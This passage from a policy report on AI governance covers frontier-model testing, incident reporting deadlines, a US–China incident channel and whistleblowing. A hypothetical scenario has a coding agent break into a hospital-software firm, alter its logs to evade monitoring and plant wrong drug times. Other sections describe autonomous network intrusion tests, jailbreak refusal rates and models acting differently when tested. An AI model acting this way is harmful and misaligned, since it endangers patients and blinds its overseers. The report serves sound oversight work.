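In Seoul, companies agreed to assess the risks of a frontier model before releasing it and, where appropriate, before and during training. They also agreed to consider outside evaluations where appropriate, and to explain what role, if any, outsiders play. A company could therefore keep this promise without letting anyone else test its models, as long as it disclosed that.

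In the Call for Control, published by the President of the Republic of Finland, leaders asked for "qualified evaluators granted sufficient access to assess risks" but did not define "qualified" or "sufficient". The Paris signatories want common technical standards, tools and methods for evaluating frontier models, according to the Government of the Netherlands' copy of their text. They also want a public repository that "could encompass" test protocols, benchmarking tools and results.

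| Promise | What exists | What is still an intention |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul: assess models before release, with outside evaluation where appropriate | Company tests; voluntary government tests of some models | Outside tests of every frontier model |
| Call for Control: mandatory testing with sufficient access | A legal duty to evaluate the most capable models in the EU | The same duty in most other countries; a definition of sufficient access |
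| Paris: common evaluation framework | Shared guidance on one type of test, from July 2026 | Common methods for agents, weapons and loss of control |
| Paris: standard format and public repository | Free testing software from Britain and Singapore | The format and the repository |

The American government prefers voluntary tests. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the White House had settled its scheme by early August, weeks after AI agents breached several companies. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reported that the leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed an industry body that would test models before deployment. It would be based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that oversees American brokers and is funded largely by their fees. An AI version would have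 expert staff and good access, but it would also depend on funding from the companies it tested.

*We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (Finlay, 2026), co-written by the Costa Rican minister Paula Bogantes Zamora, calls for developers to release new systems only after independent tests against agreed thresholds. No international text yet contains that condition.

### A government evaluation, step by step

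The institute and the developer first agree on how much access the institute will have to the model. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) cites a standard under which outside evaluators should at least be able to ask the model any questions they choose, and ideally have access to its internal workings. Deeper access makes faults easier to find, but it also gives more people a chance to leak a valuable and possibly dangerous model.

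A government may also object to another country testing its companies' models first. According to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic in September 2026 not to share new models with Britain's AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. An American official said the aim was to secure US systems first. Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute. The request did not end British access altogether, and the institute was testing an unreleased OpenAI model less than seven weeks later.

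Next, the testers choose which dangers to look for. France's institute recommends that evaluators with few resources start from the decision their work will inform and ask which results would change it, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). They can run quick tests first and investigate further only where they find a signal. However, dangers that nobody chose to look for stay unmeasured. Testers may also come to favour tests that a computer can mark. A multiple-choice exam in virology is easy to grade, but an experiment on whether the model helps a novice do better in a laboratory measures the danger much more directly.

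Evaluators testing models' capabilities have to decide whether to give every model the same instructions. Doing so makes the comparison fair, but some models may do badly only because the instructions don't suit them. The international network of institutes, now called NAAIMES, recommends in its first shared guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), that evaluators always mark answers in the same way but adapt the instructions when they want to know the most a model can do. Adapting them takes staff time, and some institutes may do it better than others.

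Tests of safeguards use the model with its protections switched on. OpenAI reported that its Astra model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber assistance, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. But an attacker can try repeatedly, and if each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, at least one of 20 would succeed 83% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI monitors accounts, so it may stop a persistent user earlier. Testing a model both with and without its protections takes longer, but a government needs both tests to learn what customers can do with the model and what a thief could do with a stolen copy.

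The testers then compare the results with a threshold. Governments have no shared thresholds, so an institute may have to use the developer's. This avoids a dispute over the standard, but it lets the company define what counts as dangerous.

The institute also has to decide when to report to the developer. An early report leaves time for repairs but covers an unfinished model, while a late report covers a nearly final model but may arrive after the developer has set a launch date. Most institutes cannot block a release, so they depend on the developer to act on their findings.

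Publication is the last step. Canada's institute argues for as much transparency as possible about purpose and method, while withholding sensitive material such as test questions on weapons. Publishing the questions would let others check the institute's work, which the public must otherwise take on trust, but it could also help attackers and let developers train later models on the answers.

### The British test of December 2026

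In *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, published on 1 December 2026, the AI Security Institute tested three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, the simulated network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The models had to break in without human help. The institute had deliberately left a way into earlier simulations, but it planted none in Zero Energy and had experts review the network's security.

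| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The times and costs come from Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*. The fastest run took five hours and cost about $50. At the median price, 12 runs with GPT-6.2 Astra cost roughly $2,000. The institute had spent five months building the test network, so a government that wants to test a stronger model next spring will mostly be paying people to build a harder test.

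The conditions favoured the models in several ways. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) stresses that the testers had disabled the cyber safeguards, so the results do not describe the public product. The network had automated defences but no security team, so nobody knows whether a team would have caught the models. A setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the institute intended, although they had no login details. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the institute compares this to an attacker who already has a foothold in the network. The result is therefore better evidence of what the models can do inside a network than of whether they can get in from outside. The institute will test the two starting points separately in the next version of the test.

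Other limits of the test may have made the models seem less capable than they are, and the institute calls its result "a floor, not a ceiling". The models had no internet access, and GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time or different instructions.

The institute concluded that the result supports OpenAI's Critical rating. OpenAI says a model can qualify for that rating by finding and exploiting new flaws in many well-protected systems, or by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. The British test mainly addresses the second criterion, and it used only one simulated network, which is a small sample of hardened targets.

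Another evaluator, Irregular, had reached a different finding. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model's capabilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". Both findings may be correct, because Irregular and the institute used different targets and the model may not have had the same head start in Irregular's tests. But a government that saw only the two conclusions could not tell whether the model had improved, the targets differed or one tester had drawn out more of its capabilities.

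### Comparing results across countries

The international network has run three joint exercises to learn why such results differ. According to NIST, the American standards agency, members tested one model in November 2024 on two software platforms, Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot, and documented their methods so they could discuss how the differences affected the results. They found that small changes in method could greatly affect the results.

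*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the second exercise, which Singapore's institute led in February 2025. Participants tested two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages, including English, Kiswahili and Telugu. They translated more than 6,000 prompts about privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to get around safeguards. Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages, and Japan and Australia repeated the Japanese and Mandarin Chinese tests on slightly different computer setups.

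Safeguards generally worked slightly less well in other languages than in English, but stayed within about 10 to 15% of the English results. The gap affected Japanese and Mandarin as well as languages with much less training text. In several languages, including Malay and Kiswahili, models sometimes gave a warning and then some of the harmful instructions anyway. A grader who stopped reading at the warning would have marked those answers as safe. In French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, the models tended not to refuse bluntly, so a grader looking for a plain "no" could miss the refusal. These findings are only indicative, because the tests used one run per language and few human graders.

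The third exercise tested agents, which can use tools and carry out tasks. All of the network's ten members except the United States took part in the second and third exercises. The AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise* describes about 1,500 tasks in nine languages for the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Even in the best combinations of model and risk, agents behaved safely in about 60 to 70% of tasks, compared with a best score of about 99% in the earlier conversational tests. Because the models and tasks were different, the results suggest that agents behave less safely but don't measure how much less.

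The participants also used two AI models as judges, whose verdicts differed from the human graders' in about 23% and 28% of cases and were more lenient in most languages. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), the full report, notes that the human graders could see the AI judges' verdicts. Some graders may have accepted verdicts they would not have reached alone, in which case the real disagreement is larger. With judges this unreliable, a ten-point difference between two countries' results could come entirely from the grading.

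For the part on cyberattacks, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran the same two models with the same basic settings, then each varied some of the settings. One model became less accurate when the testers made its answers more random, while the other hardly changed. Doubling the amount of text a model could process and write per attempt produced almost no extra successes. The models ran into faults in the test computers on 13 to 40% of the tasks they failed. They could still have solved those tasks another way, but an institute that counted such failures without checking them might have underestimated the models' abilities.

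The network's July 2026 guidance applies some of these lessons, but it covers only existing automated tests, mostly of what a model can do. It leaves out tests of agents, safeguards, a model's tendency to misbehave, and how much a model helps a human attacker. Those are most of the tests that matter for catastrophic risk. Members plan to work on testing agents next.

The exercises also left most of the control with a few institutes. Adan and colleagues found that the institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya moved from marking answers to designing tasks, but they found no record that it ran a model. A public repository would let Kenyan researchers read other countries' tests, but repeating those tests would still require computing power and access to models.

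### What a clean result proves

Suppose testers try 300 times to make a model do something dangerous and never succeed. The model may never do it, or it may do it so rarely that 300 attempts were too few to reveal it.

If the model fails at a true rate *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of no failure in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Statisticians usually ask for the highest failure rate at which a clean result would still have a 5% chance:

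(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small values of *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a model completes 300 trials without a failure, then at 95% confidence testers can rule out a failure rate above about 1 in 100, but not a lower one. If people put the model in the same situation a million times a year, a rate of 1 in 100 would mean 10,000 failures.

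This is tolerable when the failure is a wrong restaurant recommendation, but when the failure is giving help with a pathogen, even one may be too many, and the number of trials needed soon becomes impractical. The table uses an assumed cost of $168 per trial, the median for GPT-6.2 Astra in the British test.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | $50,400 |
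| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | $5 million |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | $504 million |

A simple question takes far less time than a 15-hour attack, so testers can run many more trials of that kind. The trials still have to be independent. If testers use 30 situations ten times each, and the model always behaves the same way in a given situation, they have only 30 independent trials, and the failure rate could be nearly 10%. The rule also covers only the kinds of situation in the test, so three million questions in English would prove little about how the model behaves in Telugu.

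A positive result is much more informative under the same arithmetic. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs on that network, so its true success rate there is at least about 78% at 95% confidence. Those runs were enough to show a dangerous ability, whereas 12 failures would still have been consistent with a success rate of up to 22%.

Testers can partly solve this problem by searching for the situations in which a model is most likely to fail instead of sampling ordinary ones. This finds rare failures much faster. But if the search finds nothing, testers cannot use 3/*n* to estimate how often the model would fail in normal use, because they did not sample it. For the rarest and worst behaviour, a government will therefore also need evidence about the model's abilities, its safeguards and the developer's monitoring.

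### Where tests fall short

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) is the main international list of testing priorities. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei, all writing as individuals. It describes AI auditing as immature, and its priorities include harder cyber tests, studies of how much models help would-be attackers with biological and chemical weapons, and quick, broad screening for risks nobody has thought of. It is a research agenda, so no company or government has promised to follow it.

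Time is often the first constraint on testing. The British testers had access to GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, and OpenAI published its safety documentation for the model on 17 November. Twelve runs of median length would take about 185 hours, or nearly eight days, if done one after another, so the testers must have run several at once. A single median run would take nearly half of the four days with a model as slow as GPT-6 Astra. Governments could ask for a minimum testing period, though this would delay the release. They would also need a rule for what happens if a developer changes the model during that period.

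Voluntary access is harder to guarantee, because an institute that publishes an embarrassing result may worry that the developer will withhold its next model. Bengio and colleagues call for secure facilities where outsiders can examine models without exposing the developer's secrets. Several companies have also agreed to let independent evaluators work inside them, and AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) proposes that no payment depend on what those evaluators find.

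A test before release may still come too late, because developers use their models internally first. A model can write code or run experiments inside the company for weeks before any government sees it. OpenAI now has an alignment evaluation that can block a model's internal use. This is a sensible precaution, but the company both runs the test and decides whether the model has passed. A government test before internal use would solve this problem, but the testers would need to examine every important internal version, and a company may have many. The contributors in Singapore propose starting more modestly, with secure systems that alert authorities when internal use crosses a regulatory threshold.

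Testers can also underestimate a model by making a weak attempt to bring out its abilities. NAAIMES advises evaluators to record each change they make to the instructions and how it affected the results. Testers could try their method on an older model with known abilities. If the method does not reveal those abilities, its result for the new model deserves little trust. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, and another of the Singapore priorities is research on evaluations that remain reliable when this happens.

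Finally, test results go out of date, so a regulator who relies on a first test can miss what a newer version of the model can do. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed one of the British institute's simulated attacks in six of ten attempts, compared with three of ten for the earlier version. Chance could explain that difference, since each version had only ten attempts. But in three of ten attempts, the newer version also completed a simulation of an industrial control system that no model had passed before.

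Developers update models too often to run a full evaluation each time. A workable compromise might be to repeat a short set of tests after every update, and run a full evaluation after substantial new training or when a model gets powerful new tools. Reports of incidents after release would be another reason to test again.

### Models that nobody can recall

If a test finds a problem with a hosted model after release, the developer can add safeguards or switch the model off. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, remove the safeguards and run the model unmonitored, and the developer cannot recall the copies. A government can therefore use testing to prevent harm from an open-weight model only before the developer publishes the weights.

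In Paris, developers acknowledged the risk that people will remove safeguards and said it was important to address it while preserving the benefits of open models for research and safety. They did not promise to run any particular test before publishing weights.

The usual test of safeguards is of little use for an open model, because users can remove the safeguards. The British practice of testing with safeguards disabled is more relevant, since it shows what capabilities a determined user would have. Bengio and colleagues want developers to go further and retrain a model for harmful purposes before release, to see how dangerous others could make it. Someone would have to decide how much effort to assume, because a model might remain harmless after $10,000 of retraining by a criminal group but become dangerous after $10 million of retraining by a state.

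According to the same contributors, filtering dangerous material out of the training data is currently the hardest safeguard to remove. It probably makes the model less useful to some legitimate researchers, such as those who work on vaccines. A developer could instead offer a model through its own servers for several months and publish the weights only if nothing serious goes wrong. This would delay people who need to run or adapt the model themselves, and a rival might publish a similar one in the meantime.

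Open models have an advantage for governments because anyone can test them. Kenya's institute can examine public weights without an agreement with the developer or permission from the White House. Institutes in different countries can also be sure they are testing the same model, and the network used open-weight models throughout its second exercise. But what institutes find after a model is published can only help people prepare.

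How long people have to prepare depends on how far open models lag behind the most advanced closed ones. Bengio and colleagues put the gap at 3 to 12 months. If that holds, an open model could match GPT-6.2 Astra between February and November 2027, and its users could run it without OpenAI's safeguards or monitoring. A hospital with weak defences would then have between a few months and a year to improve them. After the December result, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience now.

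## Reporting risks and incidents

A developer can observe its model far more than any government can. British testers had access to GPT-6.2 Astra for four days, while OpenAI can monitor it for as long as it runs. Governments therefore rely on developers, and sometimes on developers' employees, for four kinds of report.

| Report | Who needs it | What they can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Regular public statement of how a company manages risk | Customers, researchers, legislators | Compare companies and hold each to what it wrote |
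| Notice that a model has a new dangerous capability | Governments, and defenders of likely targets | Fix weaknesses or ask for safeguards before release |
| Report of a serious incident or near miss | Regulators, victims, other developers | Contain the harm and look for the same fault elsewhere |
| Disclosure by an employee | Regulators, legislators | Learn what the company has not reported |

A company can take months to prepare a yearly statement, but a warning that an AI agent is running uncontrolled in a hospital's network loses most of its value within a day.

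The rules on new capabilities are the least developed. In Paris, developers committed to disclose "model capabilities, limitations, and known risks", according to the Dutch government's copy of the text, but named no recipient or deadline. Companies that signed the EU's Code of Practice give the EU AI Office a report on each of their most capable models around the time of release. California covers models that a company uses only internally. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. If a model gained a dangerous ability just after a summary was sent, the state might not learn of it for almost three months.

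### The Hiroshima questionnaire

In October 2023, under Japan's presidency, the G7 countries published a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI as part of the Hiroshima AI Process. Outsiders could not tell whether a company that endorsed the code had changed anything, so the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, wrote a questionnaire. Twenty organisations from ten countries tested a draft in the summer of 2024, and the OECD launched the final version in February 2025.

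The questionnaire's seven parts cover finding risks, managing them, transparency, governance and incidents, marking AI-generated content, safety research, and benefits to society. Most questions call for a description, such as how a company classifies risks or responds to incidents. The OECD publishes the answers without auditing them and asks for yearly updates.

The first round, published in April 2025, had 20 reports. Participants included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, a large group of Japanese companies and several very small organisations, one of them a preparatory school. Meta and the Chinese developers did not take part.

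The OECD's September 2025 analysis of that round found that the larger technology companies described more advanced practices, especially for risks to society as a whole. Tools for marking AI-generated content were still uncommon outside some large firms. The analysis also showed that organisations approach the same task differently, which makes their answers hard to compare. One company may apply "high risk" to a use such as hiring, and another to a capability such as designing a pathogen. Both may report that they have teams who attack their own models, but not how large those teams are or what they found.

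The questionnaire has still been useful to smaller developers, who can copy what the large ones do. It would be more useful to governments if it asked for numbers, such as how many days outside testers had with each model before release, which would be more informative than a paragraph about the value of external testing.

### The deadlines for incidents

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Code of Practice sets specific deadlines, in days, that depend on the type of harm.

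| Rule | First report due | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 days for a death; 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| California's SB 53 | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, the police or another suitable authority |
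| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services |

A European developer gets twice as long to report a death as a security breach, probably because a breach may still be going on and other companies can protect themselves if they hear of it quickly.

The reporting periods also begin at different points. The European period begins when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to start it. California's 15 days begin when a "critical safety incident" is discovered, which excludes most events in which nobody is hurt. New York uses nearly the same definition.

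### A break-in in January 2027

Suppose an American developer sells a model in Europe and also uses it internally as a coding agent. At 9:00 on Monday 11 January 2027, an engineer notices that the agent's account has been connecting without permission to the systems of a company that makes software for scheduling drug rounds in Californian hospitals.

If all three reporting periods started with that suspicion, the developer would have to notify New York by 9:00 on Thursday 14 January, the EU by Saturday 16 January and California by Tuesday 26 January. But only the European rule is likely to apply to what is known on Monday, because nobody is hurt and there is no sign that the agent deceived anyone.

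| Date | What staff know | Who must hear, and when | What may still be unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mon 11 Jan | The agent's account contacted an outside company | Nobody yet | Whether the agent or a person did it, and whether it got in |
| Wed 13 Jan | The agent got in with a password it had found | EU AI Office by 16 Jan, counting from Monday | What it read or changed |
| Sun 17 Jan | The agent altered its activity records to avoid monitoring | New York by 20 Jan; California by 1 Feb | How long it had been hiding its actions |
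| Tue 19 Jan | The agent left a change that will send wrong drug times to wards | Police or another Californian authority by 20 Jan | How many hospitals installed the change |

Sunday's discovery matters because this kind of deception can be a critical safety incident even if it harms no one. If the company's lawyers decided that it did not show a materially greater catastrophic risk, they could conclude that the company did not have to report it to either state, and the 24-hour rule would not apply on Tuesday either. But a regulator might argue that the company discovered the incident on Monday and so missed New York's deadline before realizing that the deadline applied. A careful developer would send all three offices a short note by Thursday and correct it later.

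Under the European duty, the developer must follow its first report with an update at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. If it sent the first report on 16 January and resolved the incident on 1 March, an update would be due by 13 February and the final report by 30 April.

None of these rules requires the developer to notify the software company, though data protection law or a contract might. If someone had told the company, it could have found the harmful change days earlier. The rules also don't require the three government offices to compare the reports they receive, so one office could know only about the password and another only about the altered records.

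### Agreeing on what counts

The OECD distinguishes an AI *incident*, in which an AI system has led to harm, from an AI *hazard*, which could plausibly lead to an incident. It counts near misses as hazards. In February 2025, it proposed a common reporting format with 29 criteria covering, for example, the harm, the people affected and the AI system involved. Countries could add their own questions and still compare answers to the common ones.

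Existing counts of AI incidents are hard to compare. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026) reports that Stanford University's AI Index recorded 362 AI safety incidents in 2025, and that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, had recorded 1,664 cases of AI escaping control by August 2026, 306 of them in July. The second count is more than four times as large, although loss of control seems the narrower category. The two organisations cover different periods and use different criteria, so their figures cannot be used to tell how quickly the problem is growing.

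The Paris signatories only "recognize the value" of aligning their classifications. They name a category that most laws lack, "AI control incidents", and want companies to share information about such incidents with each other and with governments, and governments to share it with each other. They suggest building their rapid alert systems on existing cybersecurity arrangements but do not say who would run them.

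Nuclear regulators have shared the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale since 1990. It has seven levels, each roughly ten times as severe as the one below, and a minister in any country can understand "level 5" without knowing how a reactor works. A similar scale for AI would be harder to design because radiation can be measured, whereas the seriousness of an AI agent's deception depends on what it might have done next. But even a rough scale would let non-specialist officials decide whether an incident needs an urgent response.

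### The US–China channel

The American and Chinese governments announced their AI dialogue and incident channel on 26 September 2026, but their texts, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), differ on the dialogue's name, status and timing. The White House wrote that the countries had "established" the dialogue, while China's State Council wrote that they had agreed to establish it. The Americans promised the next exchange "by" November and the Chinese "in" November, so a meeting in October would have satisfied only the American text. Both governments agreed to establish the incident channel, but neither text defined an incident. Berkowitz noted that it was also unclear what each side would tell the other.

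The word "next" refers to an earlier meeting. A Chinese commerce ministry spokesman said that officials had held a first dialogue on AI during trade talks in the United States shortly before the visit (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

Huxiu suggests that a near miss made the talks urgent. It retells a CNN report that, in the spring of 2026, an American military analyst used an AI chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot produced a false report that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. Aircraft were already in the air for a boarding operation when a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. CNN published the story two days before the trade talks. Neither government has linked the incident to the talks, and the timing may be a coincidence.

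A channel for reporting AI incidents probably would not have helped with the ship. The officers who ordered the boarding thought they had caught a smuggler, so they had no reason to warn Beijing about a faulty chatbot. Such a channel is useful only once someone suspects that an AI system is at fault. In this case, someone became suspicious after rereading the report, and the military could have required that check without an agreement with China.

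As of early December 2026, neither government has publicly confirmed that the channel is operating. On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides had agreed to establish it, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The Russian state outlet Sputnik's account of the same speech, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), describes the work as still under way. A week later, public statements did not reveal who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). In September, Huxiu had identified the harder problem of who decides whether a threat is serious enough to report, which China did not want the United States to settle alone.

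It is also unclear whether the promised November exchange took place. Bessent had said that the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, and that he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. Trump and Xi met there on 19 November. The Chinese account of the meeting included a pledge of more cooperation on AI, according to China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026). Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reported that Trump said the two had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details. Either government could count this conversation as the exchange. Neither has announced a separate session of officials, who would have to define an incident.

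The dialogue may also stop if the two countries' trade talks collapse. Global Times describes the first session as part of those talks, and the countries' trade truce needs an extension by 10 January 2027.

### What a hotline can do

Some people have compared the channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War. The original was a teleprinter link that Washington and Moscow agreed to set up in 1963, after messages between their leaders had taken hours to arrive during the Cuban missile crisis. It proved useful in the Arab–Israeli war of 1967. When the United States sent aircraft to help an American ship that had been attacked, President Johnson used the link to explain the flights before Soviet commanders could misread them.

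If an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese power company's systems, Chinese officials might mistake it for an attack by the US government. A prompt message through a channel for AI incidents, giving the agent's network addresses and a way to block it, would help the power company's engineers and might also persuade officials not to retaliate.

A hotline does not guarantee that the other side will answer. After an American surveillance aircraft and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan in 2001, US officials spent hours trying to reach a Chinese counterpart. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the US Defense Secretary. According to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), the two militaries agreed in September 2026 to sign a memorandum on crisis communication, an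 agreement that suggests both still see a gap in this area.

A hotline also can't show that a message is true. If China reported that thieves had stolen a Chinese model and were using it to attack American banks, the United States would have to decide whether to believe the report, because China could make the same claim to hide a deliberate attack of its own.

In 1971, the Soviet and American governments agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and raise the risk of war. Officials no longer had to decide in the middle of a crisis whether a call would look weak. An equivalent for AI might require a government to call the other within 24 hours whenever an AI agent from one of its developers enters the other country's critical infrastructure without permission. This rule would not cover many incidents, but officials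 in both countries could apply it in the same way.

The channel would also depend on domestic reporting. If the January break-in had hit a hospital in Shenzhen, the American state laws would have brought the news to officials in California and New York. Those officials would then have had to tell the federal government on their own initiative before anyone could call the Chinese government.

### Employees who report

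If a company decides that an event needs no report, an employee may be the only source of information about it. In Paris, governments promised whistleblower channels for "employees and other relevant stakeholders" with reasonable grounds for concern. An engineer with such grounds is therefore protected even if the concern turns out to be wrong.

The EU's general whistleblower law has covered reports of AI Act breaches since August 2026, and the AI Office has an online tool for anonymous reports. The law also protects contractors and former staff. Authorities must normally acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. However, the law protects people who report breaches, so it may not protect someone who reports a lawful decision they think is reckless.

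California's SB 53 protects employees who report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no rule. But it covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who came across the altered records in January would have to rely on more general employment law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give each person who uses it a monthly update on what the company has done.

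Anonymity is difficult in either place. If six people saw a test result, the company may quickly work out which of them reported it. Employees may also fear more than dismissal, since with so few frontier developers, a reputation for disloyalty can damage a career.

### How reporting fails

Aviation once had the same weaknesses. In 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington's Dulles airport and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots never heard about the incident.

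The US aviation regulator responded by funding a confidential reporting system and, in 1976, giving it to NASA to run. NASA removes names from the reports and looks for patterns. If a pilot reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the regulator normally waives the penalty, but the waiver doesn't cover accidents or crimes. Pilots and others in aviation have submitted about two million reports. The system works largely because NASA cannot punish the people who write them.

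AI incident reports mostly go to the authority that enforces the rules, or to one that can share them with the enforcer. A company that finds an ambiguous event therefore has a reason to interpret the definition of an incident narrowly. Governments could set up a separate recipient for near misses and promise not to use those reports for fines. The promise would need limits, or a company could avoid fines for repeated carelessness by reporting it. Aviation is an imperfect comparison because air traffic controllers can see many of a pilot's mistakes on radar, while the only record of an AI agent's near miss may be in the developer's own logs.

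Sharing reports of near misses is most useful when each developer sees few of them. Suppose each of ten developers finds once in five years that an agent has switched off its monitoring. Each company may treat its case as a fluke. A shared database would show an average of two cases a year, and perhaps that all of them involved the same software. Developers would not have to report any of these cases under a rule that covers only events with victims.

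Secrecy between rivals is harder to overcome. The Soviet Union did not publicly admit the Chernobyl accident of April 1986 until two days later, after a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the radiation. Governments adopted a convention on early notification within five months, but it requires notice only when a release of radiation could affect another country. This limit helped make the convention acceptable, because a state could join without opening its reactors to general inspection. AI companies could do the same by sharing what others need to defend themselves and withholding the rest. A developer can warn that AI agents are breaking into systems through a particular flaw without revealing which model found it or how the company trained that model.

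A report is also useless if nobody reads it. In September 1977, a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and operators who misread the situation cut back the emergency cooling. An engineer at the reactor's supplier urged the company to send other plants clearer instructions. It had still not done so in March 1979, when the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island. The operators there made the same mistake, and part of the reactor core melted.

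California's Office of Emergency Services, which also handles wildfires and earthquakes, must publish an anonymised summary of incident reports each year from 2027. A developer whose system has the same fault as one already reported could wait as long as a year to learn about it. The EU has specialists, but its evaluation unit has only 36 staff. If all 306 cases from July had reached the unit, each person would have had eight or nine to investigate that month. A common severity scale would help them decide which reports to open first, and a duty to reply to the sender within 30 days would show which reports nobody had opened.

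## Limits on development, pauses and shutdown

When a test or an incident report shows that a model is dangerous, the possible restrictions range from delaying its release for a few weeks to stopping frontier development everywhere. Companies have promised some of the milder limits, and the American and Chinese governments have agreed on one narrow ban. No government has accepted a general halt or anything close to one.

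| Limit | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Delaying or withholding a release | Companies promised it in Seoul in 2024, for models they cannot make safe enough |
| Banning a particular use | The US and China put human control of nuclear weapons in writing; for other military decisions there is only an official's spoken account |
| Being able to shut a model down | Companies promised it in Paris in 2026 |
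| Waiting before a model helps build its successor | Anthropic has announced a 14-day wait for itself; a longer one for all companies is a proposal |
| Capping the size of training runs | Proposal |
| Halting frontier development | Proposal |

### Holding back a model

The strongest joint promise by companies, made in Seoul, is "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep its risks below their own thresholds. The word "develop" matters because a company that had only promised not to deploy the model could keep training it and use it internally.

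The promise applies to the risk that remains after safeguards. Suppose a model gives a novice useful help with a pathogen in 90 of 100 attempts with its safeguards off, and in 2 of 100 with them on. The company may release the model if it judges that 2 in 100 is low enough. It has to abandon the model only if no safeguard would work, and its engineers can nearly always hope to find a better one soon, so the promise is more likely to lead to delays than cancellations.

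Anthropic has chosen to delay some releases. In spring 2026, it declined to release its Mythos model publicly because the model was too good at finding software vulnerabilities, according to Scientific American. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company has delayed its next model by six weeks and is moving more than 100 staff to safety work. A rival could have used these delays to catch up.

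That is one reason Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the law to require such caution. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) describes a proposal for mandatory tests covering cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on extreme AI risks, would go further. In *Statement*, its president, Aguirre (2026), calls on every country to license AI systems twice, before development and before release. A company would then have to convince a regulator that its model was safe, a judgement the Seoul promise leaves to the company itself.

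### Human control of weapons

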